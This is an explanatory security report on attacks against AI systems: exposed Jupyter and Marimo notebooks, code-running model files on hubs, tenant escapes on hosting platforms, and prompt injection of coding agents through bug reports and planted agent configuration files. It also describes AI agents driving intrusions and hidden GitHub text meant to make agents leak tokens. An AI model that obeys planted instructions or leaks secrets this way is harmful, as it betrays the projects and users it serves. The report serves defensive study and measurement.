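CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In May 2025 it added a Langflow flaw that let outsiders run code. It added LiteLLM's command-injection flaw on 8 June 2026, according to the security company Brandefense. An entry is stronger evidence of attacks than a high severity score because it requires a report of actual use, but it doesn't show how many victims there were.

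A flaw's absence from the catalogue means much less than its presence. Sysdig noted that LMDeploy's flaw was not listed, but it published this on the day of the first recorded attack.

The catalogue also leaves out much of what the scans found. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE and a clear remedy, such as a patch, but many open servers are just misconfigured. For example, LiteLLM does not count a missing master key as a vulnerability, so even intrusions into all 191 gateways that Wiz found without one would not have added an entry to the catalogue.

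## Notebook servers: attack records and exposure

An intruder usually needs to exploit a flaw to run programs on a model server, but a notebook server is designed to run its users' code. The developer works in a browser page, which sends each piece of code to a kernel, a process on the server that runs the code and returns the result. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) explains that the notebook file is only structured text, and that a kernel for the relevant language, such as Python or Julia, runs the code in it. The kernel normally has the rights of whoever started it, so it can read that person's files and connect to the machines they can reach. Many notebook servers also offer a terminal for typing commands directly to the operating system. Jupyter advises treating permission to use the kernel or the terminal as equivalent to having every other permission.

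An outsider can reach the kernel in three main ways. The owner may have left the server without a password or token, the software may have a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login, or a logged-in user may open a file or link that an attacker prepared.

### Servers without a password

*No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 popular programs that people administer through a web page, including five notebooks. Two of these, Zeppelin and Polynote, required no login by default. Jupyter Notebook had also required no login by default until 2016, and its owner could still turn the login off by setting an empty password.

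The researchers judged 18 of the 25 programs to be open by default, open in older versions or easy to misconfigure. They scanned the internet and found 4,221 open installations of these 18, and more than half were still open four weeks later. They also put decoys of all 18 online and recorded 2,195 attacks in four weeks. Attackers broke into seven of the programs, some within hours. These totals include blogs, database panels and cluster managers, so they aren't counts of notebooks alone. According to the study, installations stay open because the software is working as designed, so no update fixes them, and because security scanners miss most of the problems. Of two leading commercial scanners, one detected five of the 18 and the other detected three.

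Aqua Security found 10,000 Jupyter servers through Shodan, and 70 of them (0.7%) let anyone in without a login. Wiz found no master key on roughly 6% of LiteLLM gateways. The gap is consistent with the difference in defaults, since Jupyter creates a token unless the user prevents it. The comparison is rough because Aqua's post is undated and the two companies tested different things.

Attackers look for the few open servers. In Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, Matt Muir of Cado Security, which ran Jupyter decoys, said that a lecturer might deliberately expose a notebook so students can run an algorithm, but that most of the exposed servers he sees are mistakes. One intruder compromised a Cado decoy in 195 seconds with about half a dozen basic commands. According to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, the intruder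 looked around using Jupyter's own terminal and then downloaded a script. The campaign's malware collected cloud credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

Decoys run by Cado, which later became part of the security company Darktrace, recorded another mining campaign. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes how it spread through misconfigured Jupyter servers, with versions for both Windows and Linux. Aqua Security's decoys attracted TeamTNT, a criminal group that ran a network of hijacked machines. On another decoy, Aqua watched an intruder run ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. All of these attacks were on decoys, so they don't show how many real notebooks intruders enter.

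### The Marimo flaw

Marimo is a newer alternative to Jupyter with about 20,000 stars on GitHub. On 8 April 2026 at 21:50 UTC, its developers published an advisory about a critical flaw, CVE-2026-39987. GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), a copy of the advisory, traces the flaw to Marimo's terminal. Marimo's other live connections checked whether a visitor had logged in, but the terminal gave a working command line to anyone who connected.

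*Root in One Request* (Raj, Kennedy and Staicu, 2026) explains how the developers could have missed this. Marimo uses a general login component that marks visitors who are not logged in but relies on each feature to turn them away. The terminal's code left out this step. In one case in the advisory, the server had issued an access token and the terminal ignored it. An owner who had set up a login could therefore believe the whole server was protected.

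The advisory's text listed versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, but the corrected entry that automated tools read covered all versions before 0.23.0. Owners running a version in between who read only the text might have thought they were safe and decided not to update.

Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports the first attack at 07:31 UTC on 9 April, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. This delay has the same limits as the LMDeploy figure because it comes from a single attacker on decoys that Sysdig set up only after the advisory. Another 125 addresses scanned or probed the decoys during the first 12 hours without using the flaw.

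That attacker connected four times over about 90 minutes. In the first visit, which lasted nine seconds, the attacker confirmed that commands would run. The attacker then browsed the files, and on the third visit read a settings file containing fake Amazon cloud keys and searched for login keys. Sysdig describes this as a credential theft completed in under three minutes, but that covers only the third visit. The attacker stole the keys about 13 minutes after first connecting.

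Sysdig says no attack code was public at the time and suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks. Raj and colleagues write that the advisory contained a complete demonstration of the attack. Both could be right, since the developers updated the advisory on the evening of 9 April and may have added the demonstration then. Either way, this case is weak evidence for the use of AI because, by Sysdig's account, the attack needed only one connection and the intruder's exploration looked manual.

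To measure how many Marimo servers were exposed, Raj and colleagues tried to open the terminal at 186 public web addresses, without running any commands. It opened at 30 of them, or 16%. They call the 30 a lower bound because their sample did not cover the whole internet, and they estimate that tens or perhaps hundreds of installations were vulnerable. But some of the 30 addresses led to the same machine, and some may have been decoys like Sysdig's. The 16% can't be compared with Aqua's 0.7% for Jupyter as a measure of carelessness, because some of the Marimo owners may well have required a login.

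The Marimo flaw entered the US catalogue of exploited flaws on 23 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), two weeks after the first recorded attack. Anyone who used the catalogue to decide what to fix first would have prioritised the flaw only after attacks had begun.

### Why notebooks hold keys, and what intruders do with them

People use notebooks to work on data stored elsewhere, so a notebook server usually needs database passwords and cloud storage keys. Owners often keep these in a settings file or environment variables, where any code running in the kernel can read them. A model server can answer queries without these credentials. Sysdig says research teams often set up notebooks outside the normal security review and give them broad cloud permissions. Raj and colleagues found that public Marimo servers commonly shared a machine with other valuable software, such as code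 repositories and remote-access tools. Marimo's documentation promotes remote sharing, which gives people a reason to put these servers online.

In *CVE-2026-39987 update*, Clark (2026) analyses 662 exploit events that Sysdig's decoys recorded between 11 and 14 April. He gives the number of sources as both 11 and 12, probably because his list contains 11 single addresses and one block of five. One address produced 195 of the events in a little over three hours, so an event is closer to a single action than to a separate attack.

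The intruders most often searched the environment variables for keys and passwords. The busiest intruder tried more than 15 ways to make the server connect back to their machine. When these failed, they took a database password from the notebook's environment and logged in to a decoy database. Another intruder used a stolen password to copy everything from a second data store.

One intruder installed a backdoor from a Hugging Face Space, a page where users host small apps. The Space's name imitated a popular code editor's, and the malware used the name of a real tool for running AI agents. The Space contained no model, so a scanner that checks models for hidden code would have found nothing. Security filters also tend to treat Hugging Face's address as safe because it has so many legitimate users.

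Sysdig describes no cryptomining in these Marimo sessions, although most records of attacks on gateways and Jupyter servers include it. Marimo could have attracted more patient thieves, but the difference could also come from Sysdig's decoys, which held realistic fake credentials and a database to use them on. That setup made credential theft especially easy to observe.

On 10 May an intruder starting from a Marimo server got much further. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder took two cloud credentials from the notebook and used one to retrieve a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. The intruder used the key to log in to an intermediate server, and from there copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but his timeline runs to about 69 minutes. He does not say whether the target was a decoy.

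Clark argues that a language model chose the commands after the break-in. The intruder guessed the names of database tables, trimmed the output as if to fit a model's limited memory, and left a planning note in Chinese among the commands. Clark accepts that a careful human programmer might produce any one of these signs, but thinks the combination rules out a human. His argument doesn't cover the initial access, which required the same simple connection to the terminal as in April.

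*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 29 May. Marimo was running in a container that could control the other containers on its host, an arrangement that also helped the intruder in Microsoft's Kestra case. Here the intruder used that control to read the host's password file and login keys. An identity token in Marimo's container then gave the intruder access to secrets stored in the surrounding cluster, including database passwords and an OpenAI key. The target was probably a decoy, because its replies contained planted instructions, which the intruder's software followed.

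### Notebook files and links

A notebook file stores both code and the output of earlier runs, and that output can include active web content. Without protection, just opening a stranger's file could run the stranger's code in the reader's browser. Jupyter therefore keeps a signature for output that the user's own code produced, and blocks active content in any file without a matching signature.

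Flaws in the software that runs notebooks can defeat this protection. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs in notebooks and this software, found no security problems in the notebooks it examined but several in the software. One of these, CVE-2024-43805, let a malicious notebook run code in the browser of anyone who opened it in JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface.

A more recent flaw affected the feature that displays a notebook as a web page. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366*, Jupyter Server showed stored results without removing active content or isolating it from the user's session. If a logged-in user viewed a malicious notebook this way, the attacker could steal the user's token and run code in the kernel. Requiring a token does not stop this attack, because the victim has already logged in. Jupyter fixed the flaw in version 2.20.0.

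The evidence for this route consists of flaws rather than recorded intrusions, but honeypots are unlikely to record such intrusions because they have no users who might open a file. A victim might also never connect a stolen cloud key with a notebook they looked at weeks earlier.

### Shared and hosted notebooks

Universities and companies often run notebooks for many people at once, and cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell them as a managed service. The operator then has to isolate users from one another as well as keep outsiders out.

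Jupyter Server 2.17.0 was supposed to confine each user to one folder, but it checked only whether a requested location began with that folder's name, according to Shodan's *CVE-2026-5422*. A hypothetical user confined to a folder called "ann" could therefore have read and changed files in a neighbouring folder called "anna". This would rarely matter on a personal laptop, but on a shared server the neighbouring folder may belong to someone else.

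At supercomputing centres, notebooks can also create a way in that bypasses the centre's normal login. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, calls a notebook "a backdoor into the user's account" from the standpoint of the centre's policies. Encryption alone did not solve this, because if users get used to accepting an untrusted security certificate, an impostor can imitate the notebook and collect their passwords. The centre built a service that places each notebook behind an encrypted address with its own token.

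The recorded attacks on Jupyter and Marimo are little help in judging the risks to commercial hosted notebooks. Sysdig, Cado and Aqua ran their own decoy servers, so their results reflect settings that a server's owner controls. In a managed service, the provider controls many of those settings, and a flaw in how it separates customers from one another could affect many of them at once.

### Notebooks compared with other AI services

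None of these honeypot or scan reports gives notebooks' share of attacks on AI services. Karl and colleagues ran decoys of four notebooks and 14 other programs, but the others were tools such as WordPress and Docker rather than model servers or gateways. Wiz published no attack counts for its decoys. Microsoft described three intrusions, none of which began in a notebook, but three are too few to estimate a share.

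The preview of Censys's annual report also gives no figure for exposed notebooks, though it highlights Langflow and LiteLLM as fast-growing risks. Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025.

Sysdig reports that attackers exploited new flaws in Marimo in under 10 hours and in Langflow within 20, although Langflow has about seven times as many GitHub stars. Sysdig reasonably concludes that obscure software is not safe from attack. But the time to the first attack doesn't show how many attacks follow, so Langflow could still have suffered more intrusions.

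## Model files that run code on hubs and hosting platforms

Many model files run code as soon as they are loaded, unlike a Jupyter notebook, which should not run its code until the reader chooses to run it. On a hub such as Hugging Face, this puts the person who downloads the model at risk. A hosting platform loads customers' models on its own machines, so a malicious model also endangers the platform and its other customers.

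### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model consists of layers that hold large arrays of numbers. When Python saves a model in the pickle format, it writes a list of steps for rebuilding the model. To load the file, a small interpreter in Python's pickle module carries out the steps in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack.

Most steps only create simple values, such as a number or a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of step that can do harm. An import step fetches a Python function or class by name, an invoke step calls it with values from the stack, and an alter step changes an existing object.

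Genuine models need to call functions when they load. A file that contains an array, for example, names the function that rebuilds arrays, supplies the data and calls the function. The interpreter does not restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. An attacker can also add the command to a working model, which still loads as the victim expects.

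*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates warnings about this risk back to 2011. In 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format that stores only the model's numbers. The loader copies them into memory without calling any function named in the file. GGUF, a 2023 format for running language models quickly, also limits a file to data.

PyTorch has tried to make pickle itself safer with a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, that accepts only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15%) contained a model that this loader would reject. To use such a model, someone has to approve extra functions or turn the protection off. Flair, a text-processing library, turns the protection off for its users.

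### How code gets in without pickle

A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not the design of the network that uses them. For a standard design, the user's software already has the necessary code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of new designs have to supply their own. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which doesn't limit what the code can do. The repository that holds the code may also change after a user has decided to trust it, for example because an attacker has taken over the developer's account.

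Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models at the time, so few models need the setting that lets such code run. But one of them is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model, so many users have had a good reason to turn the setting on.

Chat models usually come with a template that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Many of these templates use Jinja2, the tool that OpenAI's agents exploited in Hugging Face's dataset loader. Until 2024, llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models, filled in these templates without restricting what they could do, so a GGUF file could run code through its template. The library's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, that year.

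Loaders can also have flaws. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a safe mode meant to stop model files from running code. In early 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, which let a file in the supposedly safe .keras format run code by abusing the way Keras finds and creates a model's parts. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, report that Hugging Face added a rule to detect these files, but that other scanners on the hub still missed them weeks later. They list six more Keras flaws that a malicious model could use. They also found another way around safe mode, which Keras's developers confirmed and said they already knew about.

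A model can do harm without exploiting a flaw. TensorFlow lets a model include operations that read and write files and contact other machines. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, warn that the scanners on model hubs miss some abuse of these operations. Scanners can't simply flag every model that contains them, because genuine models use them too. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind, but researchers had found many malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

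### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9% contained a pickle file, and those repositories together had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, which many users may have loaded instead of the pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files had over 400 million downloads a month.

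Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3% of 10,023 repositories, using a similar popularity threshold. They included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included old models that people still download. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by extension, while Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files individually. Those checks excluded only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so they cannot explain the gap.

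New models have therefore mostly moved away from pickle, but a developer choosing among all popular models will come across it much more often than the 9.3% suggests. Some new pickle files are popular too, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### How many malicious models researchers found

Two recent studies looked for malicious models by loading large numbers of them and watching what each model did to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues tested PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used their tool, ModelShield, to test more formats on three hubs.

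| Study | Models tested | Period | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 on Hugging Face | Repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 1 in 3,390 |
| Ali and Case, main scan | 105,000 on Hugging Face | Uploaded 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Ali and Case, main scan | 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle | Same | 0 | None found |
| Ali and Case, later scan | 224,164 on Hugging Face | Until 19 August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,130 |

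The rates on Hugging Face are similar, but they greatly overstate how common attacks are. Of the 41 models in the main scan, 33 have names that include "bypass", "poc" (for proof of concept) or "rce" (for remote code execution). One account uploaded nine of them and another uploaded six. An attacker would be unlikely to label a file this way, so most of these uploads probably came from researchers testing scanners.

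Ali and Case describe only two of the 41, and two of the 105 found later, as real malware. That is four in about 329,000 models, or roughly 1 in 82,000. Even the first two may have been tests, because one came from an account called LQCTestingSpace and the other was called "test-lora-weights". Still, the first opened a connection that would let someone control the victim's machine remotely, and the second collected information about the machine and sent it out.

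The scans also missed some malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues excluded about 12% of the files they had collected because these needed extra software. They only loaded the other models and did not use them, but 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until someone used them. ModelShield runs on Linux and cannot detect attacks that work only on Windows. When Ali and Case checked 10,000 models with other scanners as well, they confirmed eight malicious ones, of which ModelShield had detected five. If it missed a similar share across the whole scan, the totals would rise by more than half, but real malware would still be very rare.

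Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims a malicious model had, because researchers and automated tools account for some of the downloads, as they do with packages. The model from LQCTestingSpace had 108 downloads in its three days online before ModelShield flagged it, but a demonstration called "joblib-scanner-bypass-poc" had 192. Real malware from the later scan had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload.

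### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The platform shows users the results of several scanners. Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions named there with lists of dangerous or permitted ones.

This method can miss attacks, because an attacker can use a harmful function that isn't on the list or pack the file in a way that PyTorch can open but the scanner can't. It can also flag harmless models, because some of them use listed functions. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attack can use it to reach a dangerous function, but an ordinary image-recognition model can also use it to find one of its own layers.

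Two groups have measured error rates on models that researchers had already sorted into benign and malicious. Ali and Case used 252 benign and 84 malicious models, and Qin and colleagues used 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 11% | 6% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
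| PickleScan | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

The results for Fickling differ widely, although the second collection includes nearly all the malicious files in the first. The groups probably used different versions or settings, or interpreted Fickling's failures differently. Qin and colleagues also left out files that a scanner could not process, which makes ModelScan's results look better because it failed on 21% of the files.

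ModelShield's 44% understates how well it catches harmful models, because it reports a model only if the model does something harmful, and 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing worse than print a message or write a harmless file. DITTO's figures come from its developers. It uses a language model to judge how a file uses suspicious functions, and when Qin and colleagues substituted a different language model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

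On a hub, false alarms outnumber genuine ones because malicious models are rare. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the conventional scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each correct one. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular new repositories and found every one benign. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a result, carried a "caution" label. Users who see this many warnings on harmless files have little reason to take them seriously.

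Hugging Face's scanners also missed most of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, fully flagging six and partly flagging one. This is a harsh test, because the uploaders had designed most of the files to get past scanners. Ali and Case considered two of the files real malware. Hugging Face flagged one, which was still online in September, and missed the other. The missed file was presented as a model that would need about 300 megabytes, but it was only 10 kilobytes, so even a size check would have raised suspicion.

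Researchers keep finding new ways around the lists. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (*ShadowPickle*, 2026) got 3,000 test models past both PickleScan and ModelScan, though a victim would also have to install or download extra code.

### The fake OpenAI repository

The most widely downloaded malicious repository of 2026 relied on users running a script rather than on a pickle file. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Somebody then copied OpenAI's description almost word for word into a new Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

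The script displayed fake training output while it fetched malware in the background. On Windows, the malware stole saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote machines. On other systems, the attack failed without any visible error. The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository. A scan of the repository could have found the script but not the malware.

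HiddenLayer reported the repository on 7 May. By then it had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled access to it.

HiddenLayer thinks the download and like counts were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that left likes, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look computer-generated. HiddenLayer offers no comparable analysis of the downloads. But if only ten likes came from accounts with ordinary-looking names, there was about one such like for every 24,400 downloads, which is hard to believe of a genuine audience.

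Even a real download could infect a machine only if the user ran the script on Windows. The number of victims could therefore be a tiny fraction of 244,000, and HiddenLayer does not estimate it. The inflated figures may still have helped the attackers by making the repository look trustworthy and putting it at the top of a list that developers read.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a related account with nearly the same script, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. Choosing GGUF because it was safer than pickle would not have protected a user, since the malicious code was in the script beside the model.

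### Many customers on one machine

A hosting platform sells the service of running customers' models, so it cannot tell customers to load only models they trust. It has to assume that some of those models are hostile and isolate each customer, or tenant, from the others.

Platforms often give each tenant a container. The containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel can let a tenant break out of their container and into others on the same machine. Containers may also share a network, storage and internal services, so a tenant may be able to reach another's data without attacking the kernel.

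In 2024 Wiz published research on three platforms where its staff had crossed these boundaries. On Hugging Face, they uploaded a pickle model and had the hosting service run it. Code in the model then obtained the underlying machine's identity from the cloud metadata service, which gave them more access to the cluster than a customer should have. On Replicate, which runs models that customers supply as containers, they reached a queue that handled several customers' requests, where they could have read or changed other people's prompts and results.

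The third platform was AI Core, a service from the software company SAP. Wiz's staff started with an ordinary training job, got around the network restrictions and found internal services that did not require a login. They eventually gained administrator rights over the cluster. All three companies fixed the problems Wiz reported.

Each of these platforms lets customers run code, so Wiz's staff could get a first foothold without breaking in. They did not need a kernel flaw on any of the platforms either. Because a host gives every customer this foothold, its safety depends on what a customer's code can reach.

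OpenAI's agents used the same metadata service in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, this time from a dataset worker. Evidently, Hugging Face's fixes after Wiz's research had not covered those workers. The agents also reached a user's private file, making this the known attack closest to what Wiz demonstrated, though they entered through a dataset rather than a model.

### The software that connects containers to GPUs

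AI hosts also have to protect the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A container needs the host's GPU driver to use the GPU, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit usually sets up this access when the container starts. The toolkit has high permissions on the host but processes container images that customers may have supplied, so a flaw in it can give a customer control of the whole machine.

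Wiz found such a mistake, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*, it was a time-of-check time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it, so the program uses something it never checked. Wiz withheld the technical details for an extended period so that NVIDIA and cloud providers could fix their systems.

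NVIDIA's fix was incomplete, and a specially made container image could still access the host's files. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23359, another flaw of the same type, which TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* describes as a bypass of the earlier fix.

CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit disclosed in July 2025, let a malicious container take full control of its host, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path, which means that a program looks for code or files in a place an outsider can control. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

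The latest flaw, CVE-2026-24260, was published on 1 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another gap between check and use and gives a severity of 8.5 out of 10. This is the fourth serious flaw in the same component in 22 months, and the third of this type. A host that relies on containers alone should expect more, which is a strong argument for putting each tenant in a microVM.

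There is much less evidence that attackers have used these flaws. A CISA record republished by GCVE lists no known exploitation of CVE-2025-23266, but CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover later attacks. An attacker would first need a way to run a container on the target machine. An account is enough on a platform that rents GPUs to the public, but inside a company the attacker would usually need an earlier intrusion or a poisoned container image.

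### Models a company already trusts

A company that loads only its own models can still run an attacker's code. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Brett Hawkins and colleagues at IBM carried out in security tests for clients. In one, the testers start with stolen credentials for a company's Amazon cloud account. They download one of its pickle models, insert a command and put the file back in storage. When the company next deploys the model, the command runs and gives the testers control of the machine serving the model.

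The stolen credentials needed permission to change files in storage, but only to read settings in SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and hosting models. An attacker could therefore choose the code that runs when someone else deploys a model, even with an account that cannot deploy one. Hawkins describes a similar attack on Microsoft's Azure ML that starts with phishing a data scientist.

In both attacks, the attackers first got in with a stolen login, then used an altered model file to spread to another machine. A scan of public hubs could not detect this, because the altered file never leaves the company's own storage.

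## Code run by models: controlled tests and attacks on agents

An attacker who hides code in a model file has to get someone to load the file. A genuine model can also run an attacker's code if it has tools and reads text that the attacker wrote. Models with tools have also caused harm that no outsider prompted.

### How text becomes a command

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of tools, often including a shell, which passes typed commands to the operating system. The model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format. The harness then runs the command, as in a cyber test, and adds the output to the text the model reads next.

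The model behind an agent reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has opened so far. As Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a model receives instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. It can therefore treat a sentence in a web page, a bug report or a file in a code repository as an order. Attackers can also plant text in the description of a tool, and *QueryIPI* (2025) tests attacks that use such descriptions to make coding agents run malicious commands. Developers can rarely keep outsiders' text away from an agent altogether. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, has to read them.

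### A leaked key, step by step

Suppose an open-source weather app uses an agent to answer new bug reports. The agent runs on a build runner, where it has a shell and can post comments. The runner's environment variables include a key for a weather service.

A stranger uses a public form to report that an app shows the wrong temperature, and adds a sentence asking for the app's current settings in the reply. The project's automation pastes the report into the agent's prompt, below the maintainers' instructions. This crosses a trust boundary because the stranger's words become part of the text that steers the agent.

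The model treats the sentence as part of its task and requests a command that lists the settings, which the harness runs. This is another trust boundary, because the model's text now controls a machine that holds secrets. The harness can check that the agent is allowed to use the shell, but it has no record that the command was prompted by a stranger's text.

The output includes the key, and the model copies it into a reply. When the harness posts the reply, the key leaves the project and appears on a public page where the stranger can read it.

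No program in this example has a flaw in the usual sense. The leak required private data, text from an outsider and a way to send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have protected the key.

### Tests on working build pipelines

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tried eleven attacks on automated workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant. They ran each attack five times. For each run, their software created a temporary repository, ran the real workflow and checked the result.

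Some of the planted text was in a bug report or in the description of a proposed code change. The rest was in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing instructions for agents. A stranger had submitted the file with a proposed change that nobody had accepted yet, but the agent's software loaded the file as if the project's owners had written it.

Across nine models, instructions planted in a report or description worked in 4 of 30 combinations of model and attack, while those planted in a configuration file worked in 14 of 18. The researchers then delivered identical instructions both ways to the seven models on which a configuration file had worked. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the instructions worked only from the file, so the choice of attacks doesn't explain the gap. Recent models mostly ignore orders in a description, but this helps little when the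 surrounding software presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Neither route worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

Some of these attacks stole access tokens. Others caused an agent reviewing code to overlook a security weakness, without running any command. In one, the planted file contained a claim that a separate team checked that kind of code. Claude reported the weakness only when the file was absent. An attacker could use this to get vulnerable code accepted and break in later.

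Two of the attacks also worked on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face's agent for proposed changes. On Hugging Face, an attack using text in an ordinary description stole a token in all five runs, but the same text failed on the other two platforms.

Other studies report higher success rates when attackers have an easier starting point. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a 2025 test in which up to 84% of attempts made the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor run malicious commands. The project had already adopted the attacker's instruction file, so the figure leaves out the difficulty of getting that file accepted. The wording of an attack may matter less than its placement. When *RedCodeAgent* (2025) added typical prompt-injection phrases to risky tasks, the share that agents refused fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, but the success rate stayed at about 54%.

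### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how many of nine attacks survived each defence, and whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Not storing the GitHub token in the runner's files | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
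| Removing Markdown files, including agent instructions | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three measures above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Serving only trusted contributors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge changes | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token out of the runner's files stopped three of the nine attacks with no downside. Serving only trusted contributors stopped all nine, but this is a limited result because every attack came from an outsider, whom this defence turns away. Limiting the agent to giving advice stopped it from merging bad changes automatically, but it still gave the maintainers a misleading review.

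Five runs are too few to show that an attack is harmless. If an attack worked one time in twenty, all five runs would probably fail. But an attacker who tried it twenty times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. Attackers can repeat the attempt for free by filing another bug report.

### Planted text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent usually receives. They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. Most of the others came from projects coordinating their own agents.

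One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks on a single day, asking any agent that worked on its projects to promote them. Many of the others were more serious. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, and nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the project's workflow. In July 2026 someone filed a seemingly ordinary bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Hidden instructions in the report told the agent that checks for duplicates to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

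The average rate understates how often prominent projects are attacked. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic, and Gemini CLI alone received four between March and August. The search covered only hidden text, so the true number of attacks is higher. But some of the 43 may have come from security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked.

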